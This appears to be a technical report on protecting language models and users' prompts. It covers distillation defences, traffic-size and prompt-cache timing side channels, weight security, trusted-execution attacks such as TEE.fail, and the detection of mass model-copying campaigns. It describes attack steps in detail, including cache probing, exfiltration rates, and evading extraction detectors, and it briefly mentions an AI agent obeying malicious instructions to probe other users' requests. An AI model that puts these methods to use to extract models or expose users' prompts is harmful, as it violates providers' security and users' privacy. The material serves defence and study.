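A defence that alters every answer affects every customer. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that antidistillation sampling often produced ungrammatical reasoning, nonsensical tokens and loops, while DOGe's output changed topic abruptly or repeated itself in other words. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found cases in which the final answer stayed correct but the reasoning mixed languages or stopped making sense. A provider that checks only final answers would miss these faults, which would be visible to a pharmacist reading the reasoning to decide whether to trust a warning about two drugs. In the Llama experiment by Javaheri and colleagues, the target model lost at least 10% of its accuracy before the surrogate model became noticeably worse.

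Changing only suspected copiers' answers spares most customers but concentrates the harm on those wrongly suspected. At Caliber's 75% setting, such a customer would lose a quarter of the model's accuracy and might not notice, since the altered scores are meant to look plausible. Doing this without telling the customer raises a question of users' rights as well as security. Dai and Dong report that none of 8,242 exam questions set off their detector, but exam questions are a poor substitute for real customers' questions. If the detector flagged someone asking about blood pressure tablets, the answer might recommend an obsolete theory as "a complementary perspective".

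Shared randomness does not reduce the quality of an ordinary customer's answers, but researchers who use many accounts would get less varied ones. Diao and colleagues recommend giving these researchers separate access. The method also requires counting how often each account asks about each group of topics. For the pharmacy, those counts could show that a customer keeps asking about HIV medicines, even if nobody stores the questions.

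### Choosing a defence

The provider should first write down what it wants the defence to do, because that determines what to measure. If it wants to reveal less, it should record which attacks still work and how many queries they now need. If it wants to make copying less useful, it should run the matched extraction test described earlier, with and without the defence, and check the accuracy and readability of what honest customers receive. If it wants to identify copies, it should above all measure how often the test flags models known not to be copies.

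The provider should then repeat the measurement with a tester who knows how the defence works. If the defence alters answers, the tester should be allowed to discard or reweight them, reword questions, spread queries over several accounts and finish training the copy with reinforcement learning. If the defence is a watermark, the tester should rewrite the answers before training on them, then report how strong the remaining watermark is and how good the copy is. If the defence fails this test, the provider should not make its customers' answers worse in order to use it.

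## Protecting weights and users' prompts on servers, networks and devices

Altering a model's answers doesn't prevent leaks that don't depend on their content. Someone on the same Wi-Fi network can record the packets that carry an answer, and another customer can time how quickly the provider's servers reply. An intruder who gains access to those servers can copy the weights without querying the model.

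### What packet sizes reveal

Chat services usually stream an answer, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the letters, but the usual methods add only a constant to the length of each message:

size of encrypted message = size of original message + constant

Suppose the constant is 100 bytes and a service sends "You", " should" and " not" separately. An eavesdropper sees messages of 103, 107 and 104 bytes. Many phrases fit that pattern, but a whole answer gives hundreds of lengths. Answers on one topic also tend to share words and structure. The gaps between messages add information too, because some tokens take longer to generate.

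In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested how much the sizes and timing of encrypted replies reveal about conversations with 28 commercial models. The two Microsoft researchers used a language model to write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal. They sent each version to each model 100 times, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, and recorded only the sizes and timing of the replies. They then trained classifiers to pick out the conversations about money laundering, and tested them on wordings held back from training.

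They scored the classifiers by average precision, the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic, averaged over stricter and looser flagging thresholds. Random guessing would score about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models and 71% on the model that leaked least.

Real traffic would contain far fewer conversations about money laundering than the tests did. McDonald and Bar Or projected that, with one such conversation for every 10,000 others, an eavesdropper could still find a fifth of them on 17 models with no false alarms. That projection rests on little data, since the paper's figures imply that each test used only about 2,300 unrelated conversations. Even with no false alarms among those 2,300, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 0.13%, or about 13 false alarms for every money laundering conversation in the traffic. At that rate, only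 about 1.5% of the flagged conversations would be about money laundering.

Even so, an employer who runs the office Wi-Fi could monitor the same person's traffic for months and combine many weak signals. The classifiers also improved with more training data, which a government or internet company could easily collect.

### Padding, batching and decoy packets

McDonald and Bar Or tried several repairs. The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect.

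| Repair | Score before | Score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add text of random length to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | More data to send |
| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Send decoy packets at random intervals | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Sending five tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most of the other models tested. But the right batch size varies. Gemini 2.5 Pro already sent about 18 tokens at a time, and the attack still scored 84%. Random padding doesn't change the timing, and the attack scored 85% on one model using timing alone.

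OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced fixes between August and October 2025. Some other providers declined, and several never replied. McDonald and Bar Or thought padding probably made the attack impractical with the techniques of the time, although better classifiers could change that.

Fixed-size packets sent at a fixed rate would protect users better, but the service would have to keep sending data even when it had no text to send. A simpler option is to send the whole answer at once, which reveals only its total length and how long it took. For the pharmacy's assistant, the added privacy may be worth the delay. If the model generates 100 tokens per second, a customer waits two seconds for a 200-token answer about blood pressure tablets.

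Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, measured this kind of leak by recording traffic from ten open models on their own server. From the packets alone, they identified the model 97.7% of the time and the type of request, such as mathematics or programming, 76.7% of the time. Random guessing would be right 10% and 17% of the time, respectively. Their observer knew all the possible models and request types in advance, and the test used only 60 prompts, so real conversations would be harder to classify. They didn't test commercial services, so their results can't show whether the 2025 fixes still work.

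### How a fast reply reveals someone else's prompt

Before a model starts to answer, it calculates a set of numbers for each token in the prompt. Two prompts that begin with the same text produce the same numbers for that part, so providers keep the numbers in a cache and reuse them. OpenAI's Jaiswal (2024) said in *Prompt Caching 101* that this could cut the delay by up to 80% for prompts over 10,000 tokens. But if customers share a cache, one who gets an unusually fast reply can tell that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

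Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, developed a test for such sharing:

1. One account sends a prompt of about 5,000 random letters.
2. A second account sends a prompt with the same first 95% and measures the time until the first token of the reply.
3. The second account also sends completely new random letters and measures that time.
4. The tester repeats this until there are 250 timings of each kind, then checks whether the matching prompts got faster replies than chance could explain.

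In September and October 2024, Gu and colleagues found prompt caching at eight of 17 providers, seven of which shared cached prompts between unrelated customers. Each test cost at most $8.44. At least five providers made changes after the researchers told them about the findings.

The test confirms a guess about a prompt, which is much easier than discovering an unknown one. Gu and colleagues couldn't reconstruct other people's prompts token by token, because one wrong token breaks the match and the attacker's own guesses enter the cache. A fast reply to a repeated guess may therefore come from the attacker's earlier attempt instead of another user's prompt.

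A standard form with one blank is more exposed, especially if the blank comes early. Suppose every prompt started with a customer's name and medicine, followed by 3,000 tokens of identical instructions. An attacker who knew the form could try one medicine after another. A wrong guess would end the match before the instructions, while the right one would match all 3,000 tokens and get a much faster reply. Developers should therefore put the standard instructions first and personal details last, which also makes caching cheaper.

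### Separate caches and deliberate delays

The simplest fix is to give each user a separate cache. Gu and colleagues expected this to reduce performance only slightly, because different users' prompts rarely share long identical beginnings. Prompts are more likely to share them when a service puts the same instructions before every question. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) found that separate caches made the typical wait for the first token about 45% longer on a 14-billion-parameter model at moderate load.

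Large providers now usually separate caches by account. OpenAI's current guide says that organisations don't share caches, and Microsoft's *Prompt caching* says the same of Azure subscriptions. The pharmacy's customers still share a cache, because their requests all go through the pharmacy's account. OpenAI lets a developer attach a different key to each customer's requests to hinder this kind of probing.

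Separate keys can be expensive. On most of OpenAI's recent models, storing the beginning of a prompt costs 1.25 times the normal price for those tokens, and each reuse costs 0.1 times. If ten customers ask one question each and share a cache, the pharmacy's instructions cost 1.25 + 9 × 0.1 = 2.15 times the price of processing them once. With ten keys they cost 12.5 times, compared with 10 times without caching. The pharmacy could instead tell OpenAI to cache only the instructions, so that a fast reply would reveal only that other people use the assistant.

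A provider can also keep one shared cache and delay each reply until the time it would have arrived without the cache. This still saves computation, but users lose the extra speed. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*, applied this to every request separately, partly because an AI agent that obeys malicious instructions could probe other requests in its own account. On a scale from 0 for guessing to 1 for certainty, the delays cut an attacker's advantage from as much as 0.98 to at most 0.07. The servers handled 98.4% as much work as with unrestricted sharing, compared with 94.5% for caches separated by account.

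Yan and Zhang's defence delays replies only after someone has tried many different continuations of the same text. This spares ordinary users the delay and works against an attacker who needs thousands of guesses to reconstruct a document. It gives little protection against someone testing a single guess about another user's prompt, because the first few attempts are not delayed.

### Security levels for weights

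A thief who copies the weights gets the whole model, free of the provider's limits and monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research institute RAND, explains why this is attractive. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running a stolen model of that kind would cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens. A summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*, gives 38 distinct methods of attack. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by the RAND researcher Nevo, includes bribery, extortion, tampered equipment and armed break-in among the possible methods.

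RAND defined five security levels by the attackers that a system should usually be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-level hacking organisations in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable of those organisations, when the theft is a top priority |

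Some companies describe their security in other terms. Anthropic said in 2025 that its ASL-3 standard, a level in its safety policy, protected weights against non-state attackers. The standard did not cover state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company, or about ten private groups with similar resources. Its intended protection is therefore near SL3 and clearly below SL4.

In 2026, Anthropic kept the standard and broadened it to cover insiders. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi's commentary on the revised policy, the company also recommends that the industry adopt SL4 and protect itself against insiders up to and including the chief executive, though this is not a claim that Anthropic itself meets SL4.

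Outsiders can't easily check even the narrower claim. The essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that weights are at most as secure as the cloud companies whose computers hold them. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams, but the essay doubts that this protection extends to such teams inside the cloud companies.

SL5, a security level meant to protect AI systems against top state attackers, is still a plan. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) lists 43 controls and aims for this protection by 2028 or 2029. It starts with buildings, hardware and staff because these take years to arrange.

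### Why limits on outgoing data work

RAND pointed out that the size of the largest models makes them easier to protect. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. The shortest time in which a thief could send it out is its size in bits divided by the speed of the outgoing connection in bits per second.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send two terabytes |
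|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days |

Honest customers hardly notice the strictest limit, because text uses little bandwidth. A group of processors that writes 5,000 tokens per second produces about 0.18 megabits per second, well under the limit of 1 megabit per second. During the 185 days, the security team has time to notice the unusual traffic, and the company may replace the model with a better one. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes such limits as part of the company's weight security.

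The limit has to apply to all outgoing routes together. If 100 groups of processors each had their own allowance of 1 megabit, a thief who controlled all of them could send the model out in less than two days. A thief could also round each weight to half a byte, which would shrink the file to a quarter of its size but make the model somewhat worse. Services that return images or send decoy packets to hide their users' topics need a higher limit. Network limits also don't stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building on a disk.

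Limits on data volume don't protect knowledge of how to build a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that an employee can pass on some of these ideas in a brief conversation.

### When the model runs on the customer's device

Running a model on a customer's phone protects the customer's privacy well, because prompts never leave the phone. But it makes the weights hard to keep secret, because the company sends every customer the whole file, which is 1.5 gigabytes for a model with three billion parameters stored at half a byte each.

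A company that puts a model on a phone can encrypt the file of weights, but the phone has to decrypt the weights to use them. An owner who controls the phone's software can wait until the model is running and copy the decrypted weights from memory. Keeping the decryption key in a secure chip stops a thief from decrypting a copied file, but the owner can still copy the weights from memory if the chip sends them decrypted to the ordinary processor.

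A company should treat any model on customers' devices as published. It should keep the capabilities it most wants to protect on its own servers, and it shouldn't train the device model on customers' records without strong privacy protection, because anyone who has the weights can test whether a particular record was used in training. Splitting one model between the phone and a server is a weak compromise, because it exposes the kind of internal numbers that Zheng and colleagues used in their attack.

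### Trusted execution environments and attestation

Larger models have to run on servers, so the customer's question has to leave the phone. A trusted execution environment is a hardware-isolated part of a processor that is meant to keep data secret even from the machine's operator. The processor encrypts the data it keeps in memory and blocks access by other programs, including the operating system. Before sending anything, the user's device needs evidence that the server really works this way. Remote attestation provides it:

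1. The chip maker puts a secret signing key in each processor and certifies the matching public key.
2. When the protected software starts, the processor calculates a fingerprint of it, which changes if anyone alters the software.
3. The software creates an encryption key pair and keeps the private key inside the protected area.
4. The processor signs a report containing the fingerprint, the new public key and a random number from the user's device, which proves that the report is fresh.
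5. The user's device checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, and the fingerprint against a list of approved software.
6. If both are correct, the device encrypts the question with the public key, so that only the protected software can read it.

The fingerprint proves which software is running, but somebody has to examine that software to determine whether it is harmless. A program that copied every question to a log would also have a valid fingerprint.

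Apple's Private Cloud Compute service, announced in 2024, handles requests that are too demanding for the model on an iPhone. Apple publishes the server software for inspection and records its fingerprints in a public log, and iPhones send requests only to servers whose software is in the log. The servers delete each request after answering it, and Apple's staff have no tool for looking inside a running server. Requests also pass through a relay run by another company, which hides the user's internet address. This makes it hard for Apple, or someone who has broken into a server, to steer a particular person's requests to a chosen server.

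Apple makes the chips, writes the software and runs the servers, so users still have to trust Apple about the hardware. Meta divides these roles in Private Processing, a service for AI features in WhatsApp that it announced in 2025. The service uses processors from AMD and Nvidia, so Meta can't sign a false report unless it obtains a key belonging to one of those companies' chips. Third parties also run the service's relay and keep its log.

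Model owners can use the same method to protect weights on someone else's computers. They send encrypted weights and release the key only after a successful attestation. This partly reduces the worry about cloud companies, provided that no one can extract the secrets stored in the hardware. The isolation that protects users also prevents the operator from checking requests for abuse.

### The physical attacks of 2025

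In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a small device between a server's processor and its memory to record all the data passing through. According to The Hacker News' *New TEE.Fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025), the equipment cost less than $1,000 and worked on servers with current DDR5 memory. Earlier estimates for such equipment were around $170,000. Two similar attacks on older memory, Battering RAM and WireTap, had appeared weeks before.

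The recorded data was encrypted, but SC Media reports that Intel and AMD use deterministic encryption. If the processor writes the same value to the same place twice, the encrypted data is identical. The researchers worked out secret keys by watching for these repetitions while a processor used the keys. In some cases they obtained the attestation keys of fully updated machines.

With such a key, a dishonest operator can run a service on an unprotected computer and sign reports certifying that the computer is protected. Because the signature is valid and the fingerprint is approved, the user's phone sends the question. The researchers showed that the stolen keys also undermine the protection of Nvidia's graphics processors, on which most large models run.

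In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no fix because physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection. Intel doesn't plan one either. This position is consistent, since the attacker needs physical access to the server, and the hardware can still stop someone who breaks in over the internet. Chip makers do fix faults that let software break the isolation.

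But many people buy trusted execution environments because they don't trust the operator, who has physical access to the servers. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* page describes the technology as a way to keep data private on servers that users don't control. A hospital that uses it when sending patients' records to a cloud company gets good protection against outside hackers and other customers of the same cloud. If the hospital fears the cloud company, or a government that could order the company to cooperate, it also needs evidence about the building that houses the servers and the people who can enter it.

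Operators can provide some of this evidence by letting independent inspectors examine the servers and by publishing a list of the processors at a guarded site, so that users' devices reject keys from any others. The list makes a key stolen from a processor elsewhere useless, but it doesn't help if someone attacks a listed processor. Apple says it photographs and seals its server components before shipping and checks them again on arrival. The TEE.fail device wouldn't fit Apple's servers because it plugs into a memory slot, and Apple's chips have memory in the same package as the processor. The researchers didn't test Apple's servers, however, and a better-equipped attacker might find another way to attack them.

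### Computing on encrypted data

Encrypted computation avoids the need to trust the hardware. With homomorphic encryption, a server calculates on encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted answer that only the user can open. Another method, secure multi-party computation, splits each number between several servers. To multiply a secret 7 by a weight of 3, for example, a user could send 2 to one server and 5 to another. Each server multiplies its share by 3, and they return 6 and 15, which add up to 21. Neither server has seen the 7. Real systems use large random numbers, so one share alone reveals nothing. The protection fails if the servers' operators secretly combine their shares.

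Additions and multiplications by known weights take fairly little computation under this method. Language models also contain steps that the servers can't calculate on their separate shares without exchanging many messages. In 2023, a system called PUMA needed about five minutes to produce one token with LLaMA-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. An ordinary graphics processor takes roughly 30 milliseconds, so the private version was about 10,000 times slower. At that speed, a 200-token answer would take almost 17 hours. Newer methods are faster, but encrypted computation is still far too slow for a large chat model. Trusted execution environments typically slow such a model down by only a few per cent.

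Homomorphic encryption is already practical for smaller tasks. Apple uses it to let an iPhone look up an unknown caller's number in a database without revealing the number to the server. The pharmacy could use it to check a customer's medicine against a list of recalled products, and run the conversation in a trusted execution environment.

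## Detecting and stopping organised copying

Someone can copy a model without breaking into a server, by asking it a great many questions and collecting the answers. Doing this through customer accounts leaves traces in the provider's records. In 2026, AI companies and the US government described several copying campaigns of this kind, mostly without publishing the records behind their conclusions.

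### What Anthropic observed

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude through more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Anthropic could observe the traffic directly, but it had to infer who was behind the accounts and what they wanted. It relied on internet addresses, data attached to the requests, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same behaviour. The accounts it linked to DeepSeek sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times and shared payment methods. When Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of the traffic it linked to MiniMax moved to that model within 24 hours.

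Anthropic described these methods and gave an approximate example of one prompt, but published no records that would let outsiders repeat the analysis. Publishing such records could expose customers and teach copiers what to hide. Independent confirmation would still be valuable, because Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and used the case to argue for export controls on chips.

The benefit of the copying is harder to establish. *Adversarial Distillation: China's Campaign to Extract American AI Capabilities* (2026), by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS argues that even a third of this would exceed "by orders of magnitude" the 6.4 billion tokens of example answers used to train DeepSeek's R1 model. A third would be about 8 to 21 times as much, and the exchanges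 were not split equally between the companies. At the same average length, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would contain only 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than the R1 dataset.

The campaigns grew after February. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes activity by seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five of them. The daily averages below assume that the first two campaigns ran for the full three months.

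| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Some of this traffic came from people who did not know they were using Claude. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts.

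SenseTime, another of the seven companies, bought transcripts of Claude conversations from resellers, according to Anthropic. A provider can't detect this kind of copying by looking for the copier's accounts, because the questions came from ordinary users of an intermediary.

### Google's report and the American advisory

Google reported more than 100,000 prompts in a single campaign to extract Gemini's reasoning. CNAS notes that Google didn't identify the company responsible. The prompts show what the senders were trying to obtain, but their number doesn't show why, since Panfilov and colleagues also ran a large extraction effort for research.

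In September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and FBI made much broader accusations in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, through direct accounts, cloud companies and resellers. They inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the core of these companies' AI development, and judged that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

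For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies listed the models copied and the skills targeted, but not the traffic that led them to these conclusions. Some entries don't fit the release dates:

- The agencies wrote that DeepSeek copied 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September.
- DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Only the older OpenAI models on the list were available by then.
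- The list for MiniMax's M2 model includes Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, a few weeks after M2 came out.

DeepSeek and MiniMax later released updated versions of these models, so the agencies may have meant those. That could explain the second and third problems, but not why a list ending in mid-2025 includes Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Moonshot list also contains gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, so nobody needed a fraudulent account to use it. The accusations may still be true, but these errors make the lists poor evidence of which model contributed to which product.

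Other evidence fits DeepSeek's early timeline better. Just Security, an online journal on law and national security, reports that Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API as early as 2024.

China's government rejects the accusations. The Chinese embassy called a similar claim in an April 2026 White House memo "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. The denial doesn't address the technical evidence about individual companies. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes the analyst Qian as saying that such beliefs are shaping American policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

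CNAS, which supports strong action against the companies, acknowledges that nobody can measure exactly how much they gained from copying. A proper experiment would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than in abstract puzzles. This may be because they copied the skills that are easiest to extract, or because their developers concentrated on skills that customers pay for.

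### Looking at prompts, accounts and groups

A provider can look for copying in single prompts, in one account's behaviour over time, or in connections between accounts.

A single prompt helps detect copying mainly when someone uses it to request something unusual, such as the model's hidden reasoning. Most copying doesn't require such requests. In the example Anthropic published, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning, which many honest customers might also want. A detector can therefore catch one method of copying and miss another, as two of the query detectors in the October 2026 benchmark did.

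An account's history can also help detect copying. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend looking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, subscriptions used far more than their price would suggest, and traffic on the scale of a large company. Anthropic also looks for large volumes of repetitive requests about a few skills that are valuable for training.

Honest businesses can look like organised copiers. A pharmacy's software, for example, might send the same instructions with every question, and nearly all the questions might be about medicines. If the pharmacy opens its assistant to all its customers at once, its new account will be heavily used from the start. A provider therefore needs to compare the account with those of similar businesses, and ask the pharmacy what it is building, before treating repetition as a sign of fraud.

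Links between accounts can reveal a campaign even when each account looks normal. The 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February case averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a keen programmer could reach. But if 40 accounts use the same payment card, send variations of the same prompt and stop within the same minute, they are probably coordinated.

The provider should give rare links between accounts more weight than common ones. A payment card shared by 40 supposedly unrelated customers is suspicious, whereas thousands of honest people may share an internet address through a university or mobile network. Links also have to be recent, because network companies reassign addresses to new customers.

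Links between accounts are better evidence that the accounts work together than of who controls them. Anthropic found that some accounts in a network used by Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Such a network may belong to a reseller with many customers, including people who only want help with their code.

How much a developer can see also depends on how the request reaches the model. The table follows CNAS's description of the main routes.

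| Route to the model | What the developer can see |
|---|---|
| The developer's own API | Prompts, account details, network address and behaviour over time |
| A cloud company that hosts the model | Possibly nothing, though the cloud company can see all of these |
| A routing service that connects to many models | Prompts, but often the service's account and address instead of the customer's |
| An unauthorised reseller, or "transfer station" | Prompts, with false or stolen account details and other customers' traffic mixed in |

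Copying campaigns spread their requests over many accounts and companies, mix them with ordinary use and replace accounts that get banned. Each company may therefore see too little to recognise the pattern.

### Comparing a window of traffic with ordinary use

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, test a way to find copying without judging any single question. Their detector, published in June, takes a window of 1,500 questions and asks whether the whole collection differs from ordinary traffic:

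1. Software turns each question into an embedding, so that questions with similar meanings get similar lists of numbers.
2. The detector compares the new window with 20 random samples of past traffic that the provider believes to be honest.
3. It calculates a distance from each sample and averages the results.
4. It raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold set by comparing honest samples with one another.

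The distance, called maximum mean discrepancy, is:

distance = average similarity within the window + average similarity within the honest sample − 2 × average similarity between the two

Suppose two questions from honest users have an average similarity of 0.3. If the new window also contains only honest users' questions, the distance is 0.3 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.3 = 0. A copier's questions might have an average similarity of 0.6 to one another but only 0.2 to honest users' questions, which gives a distance of 0.6 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.5.

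Mixing in honest questions quickly weakens this signal, because the distance shrinks with the square of the copier's share of the window. If that share is 10%, the expected distance falls from 0.5 to 0.005. At 5%, it falls to 0.00125.

Liu and colleagues tested 14 combinations of copying traffic and ordinary questions. The detector raised false alarms on 0.3% of honest windows.

| Copier's share of the window | Windows detected |
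|---|---|
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

A rival method detected 70.5% of windows at the 5% share but raised false alarms on 14.2% of honest windows. For a service that checks thousands of windows a day, the lower false alarm rate is probably worth the missed detections.

The detector needs large windows. In a smaller set of tests where the campaign made up 5% of the questions, it caught 74.4% of windows containing 1,500 questions but only 1.2% of those containing 100. It is also likely to miss a campaign spread thinly through a provider's whole traffic. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, which would reach 5% of the total only if the provider handled no more than 60 million. The method therefore suits traffic the provider has already narrowed down, such as traffic from accounts that joined through the same reseller.

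The detector can also fail if the supposedly honest reference traffic contains copying. When Liu and colleagues put copying traffic into 5% of the reference, the detector raised false alarms on 62.7% of honest windows and caught only 0.3% of windows with the same 5% mixture, because it had learned to treat that mixture as normal. A provider that updates its reference automatically could add copying traffic to it in this way during a slow campaign. But an old reference also causes problems because ordinary use changes, as when the pharmacy's customers ask different questions in flu season.

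In one test, copiers chose questions that looked more like ordinary traffic. Detection at the 5% share fell from 84% to 70%, but the surrogate's accuracy also fell, from 76.4% to 67.4%. Liu and colleagues don't claim that this would stop a more skilful copier. Their tests used public collections of questions, not a commercial provider's live traffic.

An alarm flags a window of questions rather than a particular person. If a copier sent 5% of the 1,500 questions in a flagged window, the other 1,425 are honest, so banning every account in the window would mostly punish honest users.

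### Why an accurate detector can flag mostly honest users

The same problem arises with detectors that judge accounts one at a time. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent. Its detector catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the honest ones:

- 24,000 × 90% = 21,600 fraudulent accounts flagged
- 9,976,000 × 0.5% = 49,880 honest accounts flagged

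Fraudulent accounts are so rare that about 70% of the flagged accounts are honest, the same problem as in the earlier membership-test example. The detector also misses 2,400 fraudulent accounts.

An automatic ban would therefore cut off 49,880 honest customers. If the pharmacy were one of them, all its customers would lose the assistant. To keep wrongful bans to 1% of the total, the detector could flag at most about 218 honest accounts, or roughly one in 46,000.

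Running the detector more often wrongly flags more people. If it ran every week and its errors fell on random people, about 23% of honest users would be flagged at least once in a year. In practice, the errors would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as researchers who run large tests and travellers whose network addresses keep changing.

A second check helps if it relies on different evidence from the first. The table compares an independent check, which uses different evidence, with a related check, which uses similar evidence. Both are assumed to catch 80% of the fraudulent accounts already flagged. The independent check is assumed to wrongly confirm 1% of the flagged honest accounts, and the related check 20%, because the behaviour that triggers the first detector often triggers the related check too.

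| Accounts flagged by | Fraudulent | Honest | Share that is fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector alone | 21,600 | 49,880 | 30% |
| The detector and an independent check | 17,280 | 499 | 97% |
| The detector and a related check | 17,280 | 9,976 | 63% |

Even the independent check leaves 499 honest people facing a ban, so they need a way to appeal to a person. Reviewing all 71,480 original flags by hand would take almost 12,000 hours at ten minutes each. Reviewing connected accounts as a group is much quicker, since one group can include thousands of accounts. Anthropic found one reseller managing more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. But a wrong decision about a group can affect thousands of people. The technology outlet 新智元, in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), compares OpenAI's bans on whole networks to collective punishment.

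Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate Judiciary Committee that companies have had "mixed success" in detecting misuse and have to balance preventing it against easy access. Better detection alone doesn't remove that conflict because of the base rates.

### Responding to a campaign

Before acting, the provider should confirm that the accounts work together. Investigators need to save the relevant records, look for at least two independent kinds of evidence and consider innocent explanations, such as a university course in which hundreds of students do the same exercise. They should record separately how sure they are that the accounts are connected, that the purpose is copying and that a particular company is responsible. The provider can ban a fraudulent network without knowing who runs it, but it needs evidence for all three conclusions before publicly accusing a company.

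While the investigation continues, the provider can limit the damage with measures that are easy to reverse. It can reduce the number of requests an account may send, switch off the feature under attack or ask the account holder to verify their identity. Anthropic requires such verification when it sees signs of unauthorised resale or use from countries it doesn't serve, and bans accounts that fail. Identity checks reduce users' privacy, so a rate limit is a better first step when it is enough.

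The NSA, CISA and FBI instead recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive. In the invented example, 49,880 honest users would then get altered answers. Unlike customers who hit a visible limit, they would not know they had anything to complain about.

Once the provider has confirmed the network, it should ban the connected accounts together. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation before banning them, so that it can remove more of the network at once. But at 3 million exchanges a day, the copier would gain another 21 million during a week spent mapping the network, so the provider should impose limits during that week.

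Banning accounts doesn't fix the weakness that made copying easy. In OpenAI's July 2026 case, anyone with a new account could have exploited the same weakness until OpenAI fixed how it handled encrypted reasoning. After the February campaigns, Anthropic strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes copiers had often used to open fraudulent accounts. After a fix, a tester should repeat the attack from a new account.

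The provider should also inform the people affected. Some fraudulent networks use stolen payment cards and API keys, so the registered owner of an account may be a victim, and banning them without an explanation would harm them again. The owner needs to know which key was misused and when, so that they can replace it and dispute the charges.

People whose conversations a copier forwarded are harder to reach. Anthropic found names, email addresses and company data belonging to hundreds of people in traffic from DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot. Many of these people had used other companies' routing services. Anthropic says it doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers. A provider may not be able to identify everyone affected, but it can notify the routing services, which know who their customers are.

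The last step is to share what the provider has learned with other companies whose services the same network may be using. Useful indicators include server addresses, payment patterns and the dates they were active. CNAS reports that uncertainty about American competition and communications law slows this exchange. It suggests sharing hashes, which are short codes calculated from the text of suspicious prompts, so that companies could find matching prompts without revealing the originals.

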